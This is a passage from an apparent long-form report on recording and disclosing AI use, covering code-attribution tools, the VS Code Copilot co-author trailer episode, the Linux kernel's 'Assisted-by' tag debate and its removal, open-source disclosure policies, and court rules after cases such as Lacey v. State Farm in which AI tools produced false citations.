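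When a maintainer merges a pull request on GitHub, Agent Blame runs an automated job that determines whether the merge was a squash, a rebase or an ordinary one, then uses the text of the lines to transfer the attribution to the final commits. Because the job runs on GitHub, it covers merges made through the website, which a program on the contributor's laptop would not detect. Cursor leaves the handling of rebases and merges to whoever implements its Agent Trace format, and expects their solutions to differ. Agent Trace records can instead refer to commits in Jujutsu, an alternative to Git that gives each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase.

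None of this is fully reliable yet. Git AI lists among its known gaps Git's command for renaming files and two less common commands that rewrite or replace history. Its June changelog (Git AI, 2026) includes a fix to keep notes on the right commits after a squash, and announces that attributions from forks now reach the main project. Outside contributors usually work in forks, which are personal copies of the project, so the earlier gap affected many of the people whose code a maintainer knows least about.

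Line ranges still survive a squash better than a label on the whole commit. *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code* (jvt.me, 2026) describes adding such labels by hand. It notes that the Renovate project squashes its pull requests, so if any part of a pull request is associated with AI, all of it ends up that way. If an agent wrote one 20-line commit out of ten, the label then covers all ten. The developer's remedy is to split work into small pull requests. The developer had earlier tried comments in the code itself, but they were hard to keep correct as later changes gradually replaced the original lines.

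### Edited and pasted code

Ordinary editing can remove an attribution even before the code is committed. If a developer renames variables or restructures the agent's code, Agent Blame treats the result as human work. Varadarajan defends this as a choice to miss some AI code rather than label human code as AI-written, and argues that, for the repository's purposes, the edited code is both human-authored and reviewed.

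A changed line hasn't necessarily been reviewed. Suppose a variable appears on 30 of the agent's lines. If the developer renames it with one editor command, all 30 hashes change and the lines lose their AI markers, though nobody has read them. A code formatter can do the same by splitting a long line in two. Varadarajan's preference makes sense if the main danger is that developers' own work gets an AI label. For a reviewer who wants to find unread AI code, missing labels are the bigger problem.

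Automatic recording can also give the agent too much credit. Agents sometimes write code by running a script, and Cursor suggests that a tool could compare the files before and after the script runs and credit the agent with the difference. If the script only copied a 300-line file that a person had written, a simple comparison would credit the agent with 300 new lines.

The largest gap in automatic recording is pasted code. When a developer copies a function from a chatbot in a web browser into a file, no hook runs, because no coding tool made the edit. Agent Blame then leaves the function unmarked, which is how its terminal view shows human code. Git AI marks changes between the agent's turns as human, so it would count the pasted function as human too. The accurate entry in Agent Trace would be "unknown", but a tool can record that only if it has some sign that the code was pasted.

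Hooks can fail even in supported tools. Git AI failed to attribute some of the agent's work in Cursor because of a small difference in how the vendor named the field for a file's location. A fix listed in Git AI's June changelog accepts either of two names for that field.

So a marker is fairly good evidence that an AI wrote a line, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a person did. It is weaker in open-source projects than in companies. A company can install Git AI on every developer's computer and require developers to use agents that Git AI supports, but an open-source maintainer can't require either of outside contributors.

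### Counting the lines

Reporting a percentage requires a further choice. Suppose the invoice file in the record above started as 100 lines from an agent, and the developer deleted 20 of them, rewrote 10 and added 15 new ones. That leaves 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 lines as the agent wrote them, and the finished file has 70 + 10 + 15 = 95 lines.

| Origin | Lines | Share of the finished file |
|---|---|---|
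| AI, unchanged | 70 | 74% |
| Mixed: AI, then rewritten by the developer | 10 | 11% |
| Human | 15 | 16% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Of the 115 lines as first typed, the agent typed 100 (87%) and the developer typed 15. Agent Blame would count the rewritten lines as human if they no longer matched, which gives 74% AI and 26% human. A tool that counted them as AI would report 84% AI.

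The spread is wider in sample statistics from Git AI. In one change of 104 added lines, a person wrote 28 and Claude Code wrote 76, but Git AI counts only 47 of the 76 as accepted. The AI share is 73% if all 76 lines are included and 45% if only the accepted lines are.

The breakdown of the finished file is more useful to a reviewer than the 87% figure because it covers the 95 lines the project is about to accept. The 87% also counts 20 lines that no longer exist. The line ranges are more useful than either figure because they show where the 70 untouched lines are.

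The 87% matters more to a manager who wants to know how much an agent produces, and comparing it with what remains shows how much of that output people keep. Git AI lists measuring the return on coding agents as the first use of its tool. OpenAI hired Git AI's founders in September 2026, and Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) connects the move to proving the value of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Git AI is now part of a company that sells one of the agents it measures, but its code is open source, so outsiders can check how it counts.

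Like the bands at Agents4Science, neither 74% nor 87% shows whether anyone checked or understood the work. An untouched file would be 100% AI whether the developer had read every line or none. Edits are only slight evidence of understanding, because people also rewrite lines to make a test pass or satisfy an automated style checker. The deletions could even have done harm, for example if the missing 20 lines rejected invoices with negative amounts. The developer removed those lines before the commit, so they don't appear in the diff or any of the ranges.

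The conversation might show why the developer cut them, if the reviewer can open it. Git AI links to conversations and stores them outside the repository. They may be on Git AI's servers, on a company's servers, or only on the developer's computer.

### VS Code credits Copilot by mistake

In spring 2026 Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), credited an AI with work it had no part in. Microsoft introduced the crediting feature on 4 March, in VS Code's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026). A new setting could add a "Co-authored-by:" trailer to commits that contained AI-generated code. Developers could turn it on for code from Copilot's chat and agent modes, or for all AI-generated code, including short completions. It was off by default and worked only for commits made inside VS Code.

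On 29 April 2026, Microsoft announced in its release notes, *Visual Studio Code 1.118*, that it had turned the setting on by default for chat and agent work. According to the notes, VS Code adds Copilot as co-author when Copilot changes the developer's files. The news site heise tried the new version and found the setting on. Its article *Microsoft forces "Co-Authored-by Copilot" in commits* also reports complaints from several users that the trailer appeared when they had not used Copilot. Developers found the trailer even with Copilot disabled, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*.

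Microsoft had changed a default that many developers did not know about, and the check for whether Copilot had done anything did not work as described. If the check had worked, the trailers would have been accurate, though the new default would still have annoyed people who didn't want them.

A false trailer can harm the developer. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a user who complained that the trailer was not immediately visible and worried about appearing to use an AI that their employer had not approved. In a project such as Deno, which rejects pull requests when its maintainers suspect hidden AI use, a false trailer could make a contributor who truthfully declared no AI use appear to be lying.

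Microsoft turned the setting off again. A developer named Vasyura, whom Windows Central linked to the company, wrote that there had been "no ill intent" and that some customers expected the feature. Microsoft didn't mention the reversal in its notes for the next version, *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (6 May 2026).

Turning off the setting left the false trailers in existing commits. Git includes a commit's message in its hash, so removing a trailer means replacing that commit and every later one built on it, which few shared projects would do to fix one line. Anyone who counts Copilot's trailers from those weeks will therefore include false ones, because the trailer alone doesn't show which are true.

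## Disclosure tags written by software contributors

Open-source maintainers can't make outside contributors install an attribution tool, but can ask them to write a line about their AI use. Linux kernel developers adopted an "Assisted-by:" tag for this purpose and dropped it within a year. They argued about it on public mailing lists, so the reasons on each side are easy to follow.

Much of the dispute was about where to put a disclosure. Kernel contributors email their changes as patches, and a series of related patches usually opens with a cover letter, an email that introduces the series. In a single patch, the contributor can put similar remarks below a line of three dashes, where reviewers see them but Git leaves them out of the project's history. The other option is a trailer, which stays in the commit message permanently.

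### The first proposal

Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed in July 2025 that contributors add a "Generated-by:" trailer whenever an automated system had produced a substantial part of a patch. The trailer would have covered both language models and older tools such as Coccinelle, which makes the same edit throughout a body of code. Gilbert wanted developers to be able to trace AI-written code if copyright problems arose, and to find a tool's other patches if it kept making the same mistake. He also hoped that having to write it would get people to acknowledge their AI use and check the output.

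Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that automatic formatters and test generators had long added material to the kernel without anyone having to declare them. He also argued that a tool's name doesn't show how somebody used it, so he preferred a sentence in the cover letter. Kees Cook agreed about the cover letter, but said that by an unwritten rule, developers already explain in prose their use of complex tools such as Coccinelle.

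Sasha Levin asked which uses of a tool would require disclosure. Clippy, a checker for the programming language Rust, can suggest a correction to a line of code or make the change automatically. An editor can complete a variable name or write a whole function from a comment. Levin gave the example of Copilot finishing a one-line definition he had started, and Gilbert admitted he didn't know whether that should be disclosed.

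Steven Rostedt gave an example that supports disclosure. He had received a patch written entirely by AI and learned this only later, from a news article. He wrote that if he had known, he would have examined the patch a little more thoroughly and found a very minor mistake in it. Disclosure is meant to prompt this kind of extra scrutiny, but he was judging in hindsight and already knew the patch contained a mistake.

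### The adopted rule

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on what enters the kernel, wanted AI treated like any other tool. Replying to draft guidelines for tool-generated content in November 2025, he argued that contributors should say when a tool helped produce a patch and explain how they used it (Torvalds, 2025). He has also argued that people who submit careless AI output won't label it, so a disclosure rule can guide only those who mean well.

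The kernel's leading maintainers reached a consensus at their 2025 summit, and Levin, who had doubted that anyone could draw a line, wrote it up. Levin, in *[PATCH v2] docs*, addressed the guidance partly to the coding assistants themselves, so that they could read the instructions and comply. The rule shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Contributions with AI help "should" carry a tag in this format:

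```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The bracketed fields were for optional analysis tools, so a complete tag might read "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse". Contributors were not to list basic tools such as Git, compilers and editors.

The rule was stricter about a different trailer, "Signed-off-by:", which AI agents were never allowed to add. A contributor uses this line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license, and only a human can legally make that certification. The person who signed off had to review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, whereas "Assisted-by:" only described how the patch came about.

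Many contributors did not know about the new tag, so Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, proposed adding it to the main guide for submitting patches, hoping a few more would see it. The wording in Corbet's *[PATCH] docs* was firmer than the original "should". Under his proposal, contributors needed to acknowledge any advanced coding tool they had used, and not doing so might impede acceptance of their work.

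### The dispute over model names

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, another maintainer, asked what all this detail was for. In *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, he proposed shortening the tag to something like "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Reviewers would still know from it that they might want to look carefully. He complained that the kernel's history had begun to work like free advertising for AI companies.

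Corbet (2026), answering in the same thread, recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or if the model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw, developers could find the commits it might have tainted. He would not guess whether either use would ever matter. Mark Brown (2026) remembered a more immediate purpose, helping maintainers assess patches, but he suspected that the differences they saw came from the skill of the person using the tool. If he is right, a reviewer would learn little from the model's name. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in Carvalho Chehab (2026), objected that some developers work with unreleased models whose names they may not be free to publish.

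Several people wanted to know how the contributor had used the AI. One suggested adding comments after the tag, such as "translate commit message", "generate some test cases" or "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner replied that nobody would enforce this consistently across the kernel, and that each part of the project could set its own rules. Hellwig (2026) argued that the useful attributions are those that include the actual Coccinelle or sed script (a short program that edits text) in the commit message. A reviewer can work out from the script what it should have changed, but can't do the same with a prompt to a language model, because the same prompt can produce different code each time.

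In *[PATCH] Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution (2026)*, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the kernel's attribution requirement, arguing that the data was flawed and that it was unclear why anyone was collecting it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, asked him not to, saying that the tag was already useful for many patches in his own areas.

Corbet circulated Brauner's shorter version again on 22 July and was nervous about applying it without a clear consensus (Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). He also reported that at least one maintainer removed the tags from patches before accepting them, which he thought would "undermine the whole policy". Removing the tags would defeat later attempts to trace a model's code. It would do less harm to review, because the tag is still in the emailed patch that reviewers read.

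Ryabitsev had opposed a trailer a year earlier, but now offered a more detailed version. He had found it easy to teach an agent to note what it had done, for example "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". He did not ask Corbet to include it in the patch.

| Version | Example | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert, July 2025 | `Generated-by: Example Tool 2.3` | A tool produced a substantial part |
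| Rule in Linux 7.0 | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus` | An AI helped, and which one |
| Brauner, July 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM` | An AI helped |
| Ryabitsev, July 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` | An AI helped with these three kinds of work |

Of these, Ryabitsev's is the most useful to a reviewer. If the same model wrote the code and its tests, both may rest on the same misunderstanding, so passing tests are weaker evidence than usual. The word "design" also gives the reviewer a reason to ask whether the approach is right before reading the details. But "codegen" could mean ten lines or a thousand, and the note doesn't show whether the contributor checked anything.

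### Removal of the tag

The maintainers agreed to drop the requirement at their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, and Levin wrote the patch to remove it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) summarizes his reasons. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the nearly finished Linux 7.3 carried the tag, but developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others left the tag out deliberately. Maintainers therefore couldn't tell from the tag whether a patch involved AI. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the requirement.

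The count leaves out any tags that maintainers removed before accepting a patch, so somewhat more than 10% of contributors may have complied. Even so, a missing tag was weak evidence that a commit was made without AI. If AI had helped with half of all commits and every tag was truthful, then of every 100 commits, 10 would have a tag and 40 of the other 90 would involve AI without one. A reviewer who saw no tag would lower their estimate of the chance that AI was involved only from 50% to 44%.

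The tags people did write could still be useful, despite Levin's figures. When a patch had a tag, a reviewer had good reason to believe it, and Kroah-Hartman had found such tags helpful in July.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, objected to the removal. According to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), a Russian report on the exchange, he accepted that some people would always evade a disclosure rule, but thought the project should still record what it expects. Torvalds replied that the kernel would not make "stupid rules" against using tools for particular jobs, and compared such rules to forbidding compilers. He expects developers to understand what they are doing, whichever tools they use. His argument is a good one against a ban, but a disclosure rule doesn't stop anyone from using a tool. The argument also fits poorly with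 his view in 2025 that people should describe how they used a tool.

The maintainers still want to know how a contributor created a patch, according to a report by the Linux news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the decision. They want this information in the cover letter. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), therefore overstates the change.

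By early November, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer had a section on attribution or mentioned "Assisted-by:". It still banned sign-offs by AI and required submitters to review the code, and it referred readers to separate guidelines on generated content. Pinchart had pointed out in the July thread on removal that those guidelines also ask contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools, and Linuxiac reported that the maintainers would leave the guidelines unchanged.

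The current page also has instructions for AI assistants that find and fix bugs. An assistant should try to write a program that reproduces the bug, and test its fix. If it could not reproduce the bug, or build or test the fix, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. This statement is more useful than the old tag was because the reviewer learns which checks still have to be done, whether a person or an AI wrote the fix.

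### During review or in the permanent record

In July, Pinchart had held that he needed the information but not the tag. He told Layton that he used the information to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it (quoted in a later message in the thread on removal), and Kroah-Hartman said much the same. Layton asked why they needed a tag when contributors could put the information in the cover letter. Brauner thought the value to reviewers was questionable, and that if the information mattered mostly during review, it was just noise in the permanent history.

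In a reply to Brauner, Pinchart (2026) cited Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, as a precedent. He quoted LWN's summary of the Kubernetes policy, which requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids them from listing an AI as co-author or crediting one with trailers such as "Assisted-by:". A project can therefore require disclosure without putting it in the commit history, as the kernel's tag does.

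Removing the trailer does have a drawback. LPAR complains that if serious defects appear later, nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. The cover letters remain in public mailing-list archives, but someone would have to match them to commits and interpret each contributor's wording. In 2025, Ryabitsev had suggested a standard footer for cover letters to make them searchable.

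LPAR also argues that hiding which parts are AI-generated could make Linux's license impossible to enforce in the United States, where AI output by itself gets no copyright protection. The old tag would not have helped much with that, because it covered a whole commit and did not identify which lines the AI wrote.

Moving the disclosure to the cover letter doesn't stop contributors from leaving it out, since a sentence there is as easy to forget or avoid as a trailer. The sentence is also harder to check automatically than a tag with a fixed format, which the kernel's patch-checking script could recognize. But a sentence has room for details. When Torvalds posted a patch series written with Claude Code that same October, he said that the assistant had written the implementation, the tests and the initial documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction. He had run the benchmarks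 himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, according to a report by The New Stack that Slashdot quotes. They might have found it without his explanation, since a patch from Torvalds attracts a lot of attention.

### Distrust of honest contributors

If disclosing AI use brings extra suspicion, contributors who disclose it are worse off than those who hide it. Developers of the Glasgow Haskell Compiler (GHC), the main compiler for the programming language Haskell, argued about this in July 2026 while discussing an AI policy. Tom (2026), writing on a Haskell mailing list, reported that about half of the voters on the project's site considered any use of a language model inappropriate. Moritz Angermann replied that disclosure would then both record where code came from and mark it as produced in a way the project did not fully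 accept, even if the contributor had met every requirement on understanding and quality.

Supporters of disclosure answered that programmers have always declared code copied from elsewhere, as a courtesy and often as a legal duty, without anyone taking it as an admission of poor work. Under the proposed policy, reviewers also couldn't reject a patch merely because an AI had generated it, but they could still leave it waiting. Pinchart's remark about priority shows that some maintainers use disclosure to decide what to read first.

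Angermann's point is strongest in projects where many people object to AI altogether, because a reviewer there may use the disclosure to act on that objection rather than to look for likely errors. Projects can reduce the problem by deciding separately whether to accept AI-assisted work, and by asking all contributors what they tested, so that the question doesn't single out those who used AI.

### Code that the contributor only read

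Linebender, a group of graphics projects written in Rust, requires contributors to disclose code that an AI agent wrote with a lot of initiative, even if they have double-checked every line. In the maintainers' experience, people overestimate how well they understand such code. They think code that someone wrote calls for a different level of scrutiny than code that someone read after an AI wrote it.

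This is a better argument for disclosure than the fear that strangers will submit careless work. A contributor who sincerely writes "I understand all of this" may be wrong, and a reviewer who knows that an agent wrote the code has a reason to ask follow-up questions. However, the maintainers cite only their own experience, and reviewing a colleague's code also means reading what someone else wrote. The maintainers also expect contributors to review their own changes before asking anyone else to.

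They partly answer Levin's question about where to draw the line. Contributors don't need to disclose AI completions of single lines or small blocks of routine code. Once Copilot's suggestions contain several semicolons, which in Rust usually means several statements, contributors should treat them as AI-written code. By that rule of thumb, Levin's one-line definition would be exempt. Contributors must also disclose code they wrote themselves from an AI's plan and code they pasted from a chatbot. Automatic tools miss both, so an honest contributor's written disclosure can be more complete than a log.

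Linebender's contributors put the disclosure in the pull request description so that it ends up in the final commit message. Brauner wanted to keep such disclosures out of that permanent record. Linebender's maintainers ask people not to declare that a change is free of AI, because nobody can verify this.

### How many projects ask

Hora and Robbes took the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects that had at least 100 commits and had been active in 2026. Of these, 752 had a file of contribution guidelines. The researchers searched those files for AI-related terms, read the matches by hand and added separate AI policy files, which gave them 118 policies. They counted 60 of these (51%) as requiring disclosure, which is 6% of the original 1,000 projects. Four policies expressly did not require it, and the remaining 54 took no clear position.

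Fewer than 60 projects make disclosure compulsory, because the figure of 60 includes Electron, whose maintainers only "encourage" it. Some policies apply only to "significant" or "meaningful" AI use, and contributors could reasonably interpret those words differently. More projects, 88 of the 118, require a human to oversee the contribution. Outside this sample, the developers of Debian, a Linux-based operating system, voted to make disclosure optional but quality mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*.

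Hora and Robbes took the rationale that disclosure helps reviewers from the wording of the policies and did not test it. They also did not establish how often contributors disclose.

Among the projects they quote, picoclaw has one of the more detailed rules. Every pull request must state one of three levels:

- **Fully AI-generated:** the AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
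- **Mostly AI-generated:** the AI produced a draft, and the contributor made significant modifications.
- **Mostly human-written:** the contributor led, and the AI provided suggestions or nothing at all.

The fully AI-generated level includes a claim that the contributor reviewed the code. Someone who submits an agent's work without reading it therefore has no accurate option, and if they choose the closest one, they falsely claim to have reviewed it. A maintainer who sees that level learns that an AI wrote all the code, but still has to ask what the contributor checked.

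## Disclosing AI use in legal drafting

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a document in a US federal court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports its arguments. This certification is much like picoclaw's "reviewed and validated" claim, and it applies equally whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. For the lawyers on a case, disclosing AI use helps only if it prompts a check that Rule 11 already required and that they would otherwise have skipped.

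Several people may review a legal draft, and each could use a record of AI use differently:

- A supervising lawyer could ask to see the cases an AI found before approving a junior colleague's draft. The Law Society of Alberta, which regulates lawyers in that Canadian province, advises against relying on an AI-written memo without reviewing the source materials.
- Co-counsel, meaning lawyers from another firm on the same side, could find out whether anyone had checked the research they received.
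- The opponent, who has the strongest motive to find mistakes, could look up every citation in the AI-written passages.
- The judge, or a law clerk who assists the judge, could do the same before relying on the document in a ruling.

Anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, but someone has to read the case to check whether it supports the argument.

### Lacey v. State Farm

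Jacquelyn Lacey sued the insurer State Farm, and the two sides disagreed about which internal documents State Farm could withhold as privileged. The federal court for central California appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle that dispute. His sanctions order (C.D. Cal. 2025) describes what went wrong and includes the lawyers' sworn statements.

Two firms represented Lacey. Trent Copeland of Ellis George was busy preparing for a trial, so on 9 April 2025 he emailed a rough outline of a brief to colleagues at K&L Gates. He had done part of the research with Google's Gemini and two AI tools made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, but he didn't mention this. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, wrote the brief from the outline. He added cases from his own research on Westlaw, a legal database, and checked that they were valid and supported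 his points, but he did not check the cases from the outline.

Ellis George filed the brief on 14 April. Wilner found some of its authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked them up. A long quotation did not appear in the case the brief cited for it, and another case did not seem to exist. He emailed the lawyers about both, and roughly two hours later they filed a new version that replaced those two citations but still contained about half a dozen AI errors. In an accompanying email, Vahedy wrote that they had included the two references "inadvertently".

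Wilner then ordered the lawyers to state under oath whether they had used AI, and to review every citation. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. The lawyers' own list, which includes minor slips, has ten entries: two cases that apparently don't exist, six faulty quotations and two wrong page numbers.

Wilner struck Lacey's briefs and refused her any further documents in the privilege dispute. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with about $26,100 covering his own fees and $5,000 going toward State Farm's legal costs, but he did not penalize any lawyer individually. He wrote that he had come close to putting the false material into a judicial order.

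### Whether a record would have prompted a check

Wilner thought that Copeland had put his colleagues "in harm's way" by not telling them where the outline came from. Vahedy probably would have acted differently if he had known. He had checked the cases he had found on his own, so he knew how to do it and had made time for it. He trusted the outline because he had once worked at Ellis George and believed the firm had already checked its sources. A note that some of the cases came from an AI would have given him a reason to doubt that they had been checked. Vahedy gave this account while defending himself against possible sanctions, but Wilner had no reason to disbelieve it.

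Copeland's behavior is evidence that knowing about AI use is not enough to ensure that citations get checked. He knew he had used AI, had read the State Bar of California's guidance, and understood that he had to double-check sources. Yet when Wilner reported two bad citations, Copeland sent his colleagues replacements for those two and did not have the rest checked. His trial was due to start that day. A line in an email disclosing the AI use might therefore not have been enough for Vahedy either.

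The statements also show that each lawyer thought somebody else was checking. Vahedy believed that Ellis George had checked the outline. Copeland assumed that the people drafting the brief would check it. Ryan Keech, the K&L Gates partner, assumed that someone would check all the citations before filing. A note that nobody had checked the cases would have been more useful than an "AI-assisted" label, as with the Linux kernel's rule on untested bug fixes.

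K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from AI tools until they had completed training, but the block did not cover text that another firm emailed to them. Tools that attribute code automatically miss pasted code for much the same reason. Even Copeland could not tell afterwards whether an AI had produced the errors or he had made them while copying out his research.

Some firms now track AI use in research and drafting through internal protocols, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). If such a record stays with the draft, the lawyer who signs the final version can at least consult it.

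### What courts ask filers to state

Courts with special rules on AI ask filers to declare that they used it, identify the passages it wrote, certify that someone checked the citations, or do some combination of these.

The Canadian Federal Court introduced a declaration for AI-generated content in December 2023. The current notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires a party to make the declaration in the first paragraph of a document. The declaration can cover the document "either in its entirety or only for specifically identified paragraphs", so it can direct readers to particular passages. The sample declaration names paragraphs 20–30. The court's web page on AI, *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still referred parties to the notice as of its September 2025 update.

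The requirement to declare AI use applies when an AI's role resembles that of a co-author. Lawyers don't have to declare an AI's suggestions if they consider them and make the changes themselves. But *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a video in which Justice Alan Diner explained that asking an AI for the leading cases on a point requires a declaration, even if a person then verifies them. A judge therefore can't tell from a declaration whether anyone has checked the cases.

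José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, adopted a policy in May 2025 that requires filers to identify the AI-generated portions, name the tools and certify that they have checked all citations for accuracy, according to Law360's *Judges' AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist*. The tool's name is probably the least useful of these requirements. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots, but Copeland had also used tools made for lawyers.

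Law360 Canada reports that parties in Ontario must certify that every case they cite is authentic. This applies however they found the case, so they don't have to decide what counts as AI use. But if "authentic" means only that the case exists, the certificate would cover just two of the ten entries on the *Lacey* lawyers' list. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), quoted in the University of Alberta's *Selected Canadian Legal Decisions and Directives Regarding Generative AI*, an Ontario judge said lawyers must also read the cases they rely on and ensure that a person reviews anything an AI prepared.

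In November 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, including the citations and legal analysis. King & Spalding's *U.S. Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024) gives the wording. The court rejected the proposal, explaining in *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* that existing rules already require careful checking and warning that "I used AI" would not excuse a breach. The announcement, *Court Action on Proposed AI Rule*, is still on the court's website.

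In Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, retired federal judge Paul Grimm called the Fifth Circuit's decision not to adopt an AI rule wise because lawyers already have a duty to be diligent and to certify what they file. Some trial judges agree. The law firm Baker Botts reports that in June 2026 a judge in the Eastern District of Virginia said the court's Alexandria Division planned no AI-specific orders but would sanction lawyers who cite false cases.

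The table below applies each approach to the *Lacey* brief, on the assumption that the lawyers had complied.

| Approach | Example | Likely effect on the *Lacey* brief |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration that the filer used AI | Canadian Federal Court | Wilner would have had a reason to look up all 27 citations |
| Identification of AI-written passages | Judge Arteaga | Wilner could have started with the outline's citations, if the lawyers had kept track of them |
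| Certificate that cited cases are authentic | Ontario | Somebody should have found the two nonexistent cases, but not necessarily the six faulty quotations |
| No special rule | Fifth Circuit | None, since the lawyers already had a duty to check |

Grimm is right that the duty already existed, but it did not prevent the errors in *Lacey*. A certificate might not have prevented them either. Copeland signed the brief assuming that someone had finished checking the citations, so he could have signed a certificate in good faith. The certificate would have helped only if signing it had made him ask who had checked them. A form that required the checker's name would make that question harder to skip.

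A declaration also depends on what the signer knows. Copeland knew about the AI, but if Vahedy had signed the brief, he would have left the declaration out in good faith. The Federal Court's notice partly addresses this by requiring lawyers who take over a case to make their best efforts to find out whether the drafts they inherit contain AI-generated content. Diner added that if they can't find out but suspect it, they should declare the suspicion.

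### A handful of declarations

Very few people have complied with the Canadian Federal Court's notice. In November 2024 Diner said the court had received two declarations since introducing the requirement. He was sure AI had played a part in more than two of the roughly 24,000 cases the court expected that year. Paul Crampton, then the court's chief justice, later put the 2024 total at "three or four" in almost 28,000 filings, according to National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. By May 2025 the count was four or five, according to the CBA minutes, although over half of the attendees at a recent immigration meeting had said they used AI.

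Four declarations in 28,000 filings is one in 7,000. Nobody knows how many filings needed one, because a lawyer can use AI without letting it write any part of a document. But even if only 1% of the filings had contained AI-written content, 280 would have needed a declaration, and the four declarations made would be about 1.4% of that number.

Crampton suggested that people were either not using AI to draft, unaware of the notice or deliberately ignoring it. The notice also gives them little reason to comply. Under it, the court will not draw an adverse inference from a declaration alone, but Crampton expects other parties to check declared filings much more carefully. These positions are consistent, since checking a citation doesn't mean assuming it's false. Still, lawyers have the same reason to stay silent as open-source contributors do, and those who cite real cases accurately are unlikely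 to be caught.

Courts can discover undeclared AI use when the citations are bad. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025) recounts that the judge in *Hussein v. Canada* (2025) could not locate some of the authorities an immigration lawyer had cited. After several directions from the court, the lawyer revealed having used Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration lawyers. Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* reports that the tool had invented two cases. Schmitz's *Lawyer ordered to pay costs for non-disclosure of gen AI use* (2025) describes an immigration lawyer who had to pay costs personally for two defective AI-generated precedents and for failing to disclose the AI use.

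In *Hussein*, the missing declaration gave the court another ground for criticism, but only after someone had looked up the cited cases. Penalties for not declaring AI use may persuade more lawyers to declare it, but so far judges have rarely had advance warning from a declaration.

### How judges treat declared filings

Diner said a declaration lets judges, law clerks and opposing lawyers make the checks they want, and he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of them. The court has good reason to want their help. According to the CBA minutes, it received an average of 6,000 immigration cases a year in the five years before COVID and expected 32,000 in 2025, with no additional judges.

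Opponents can't always check citations in time. In *Lacey*, both sides filed their briefs on the same day and could not reply to each other, so State Farm's lawyers couldn't check Lacey's citations before Wilner read them. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to check citations at all.

There appears to be no published evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether judges or clerks examine filings that declare AI use differently from others. Crampton and Diner describe how they expect people to use declarations, but the Federal Court has received too few to test those expectations.

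Judges elsewhere in Canada describe having to check filings whether or not they declare AI use. In *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026), Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Superior Court of Quebec, says that when judges and clerks can't take references at face value, they may have to check every authority in a filing. She adds that many litigants ignore disclosure requirements or don't realize that a tool they used was AI. Justice Steven Hinkley of the Alberta Court of Justice says that reading a submission is now two jobs instead of one, because he also has to ask whether the cited cases exist and support the argument.

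Hinkley worries less about lawyers' filings than about those from people who represent themselves. He decides what to check closely based on what he knows about the filer, much as Ghostty's maintainers do with vouching. That is sensible when almost nobody declares AI use, but Wilner would have made a mistake if he had trusted the *Lacey* brief because it came from two established law firms.

Judges also supervise drafts by their own staff. Murph (2026) reports in *Guardrails First* that two US federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, acknowledged in October 2025 that staff had used AI to draft orders containing factual errors. The errors included misidentified people and misquoted state law. Both judges said the drafts had not gone through their usual review. An AI label could not have helped a reviewer who never received the draft, though it might have made staff less willing to skip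 review.

### Counts of false citations

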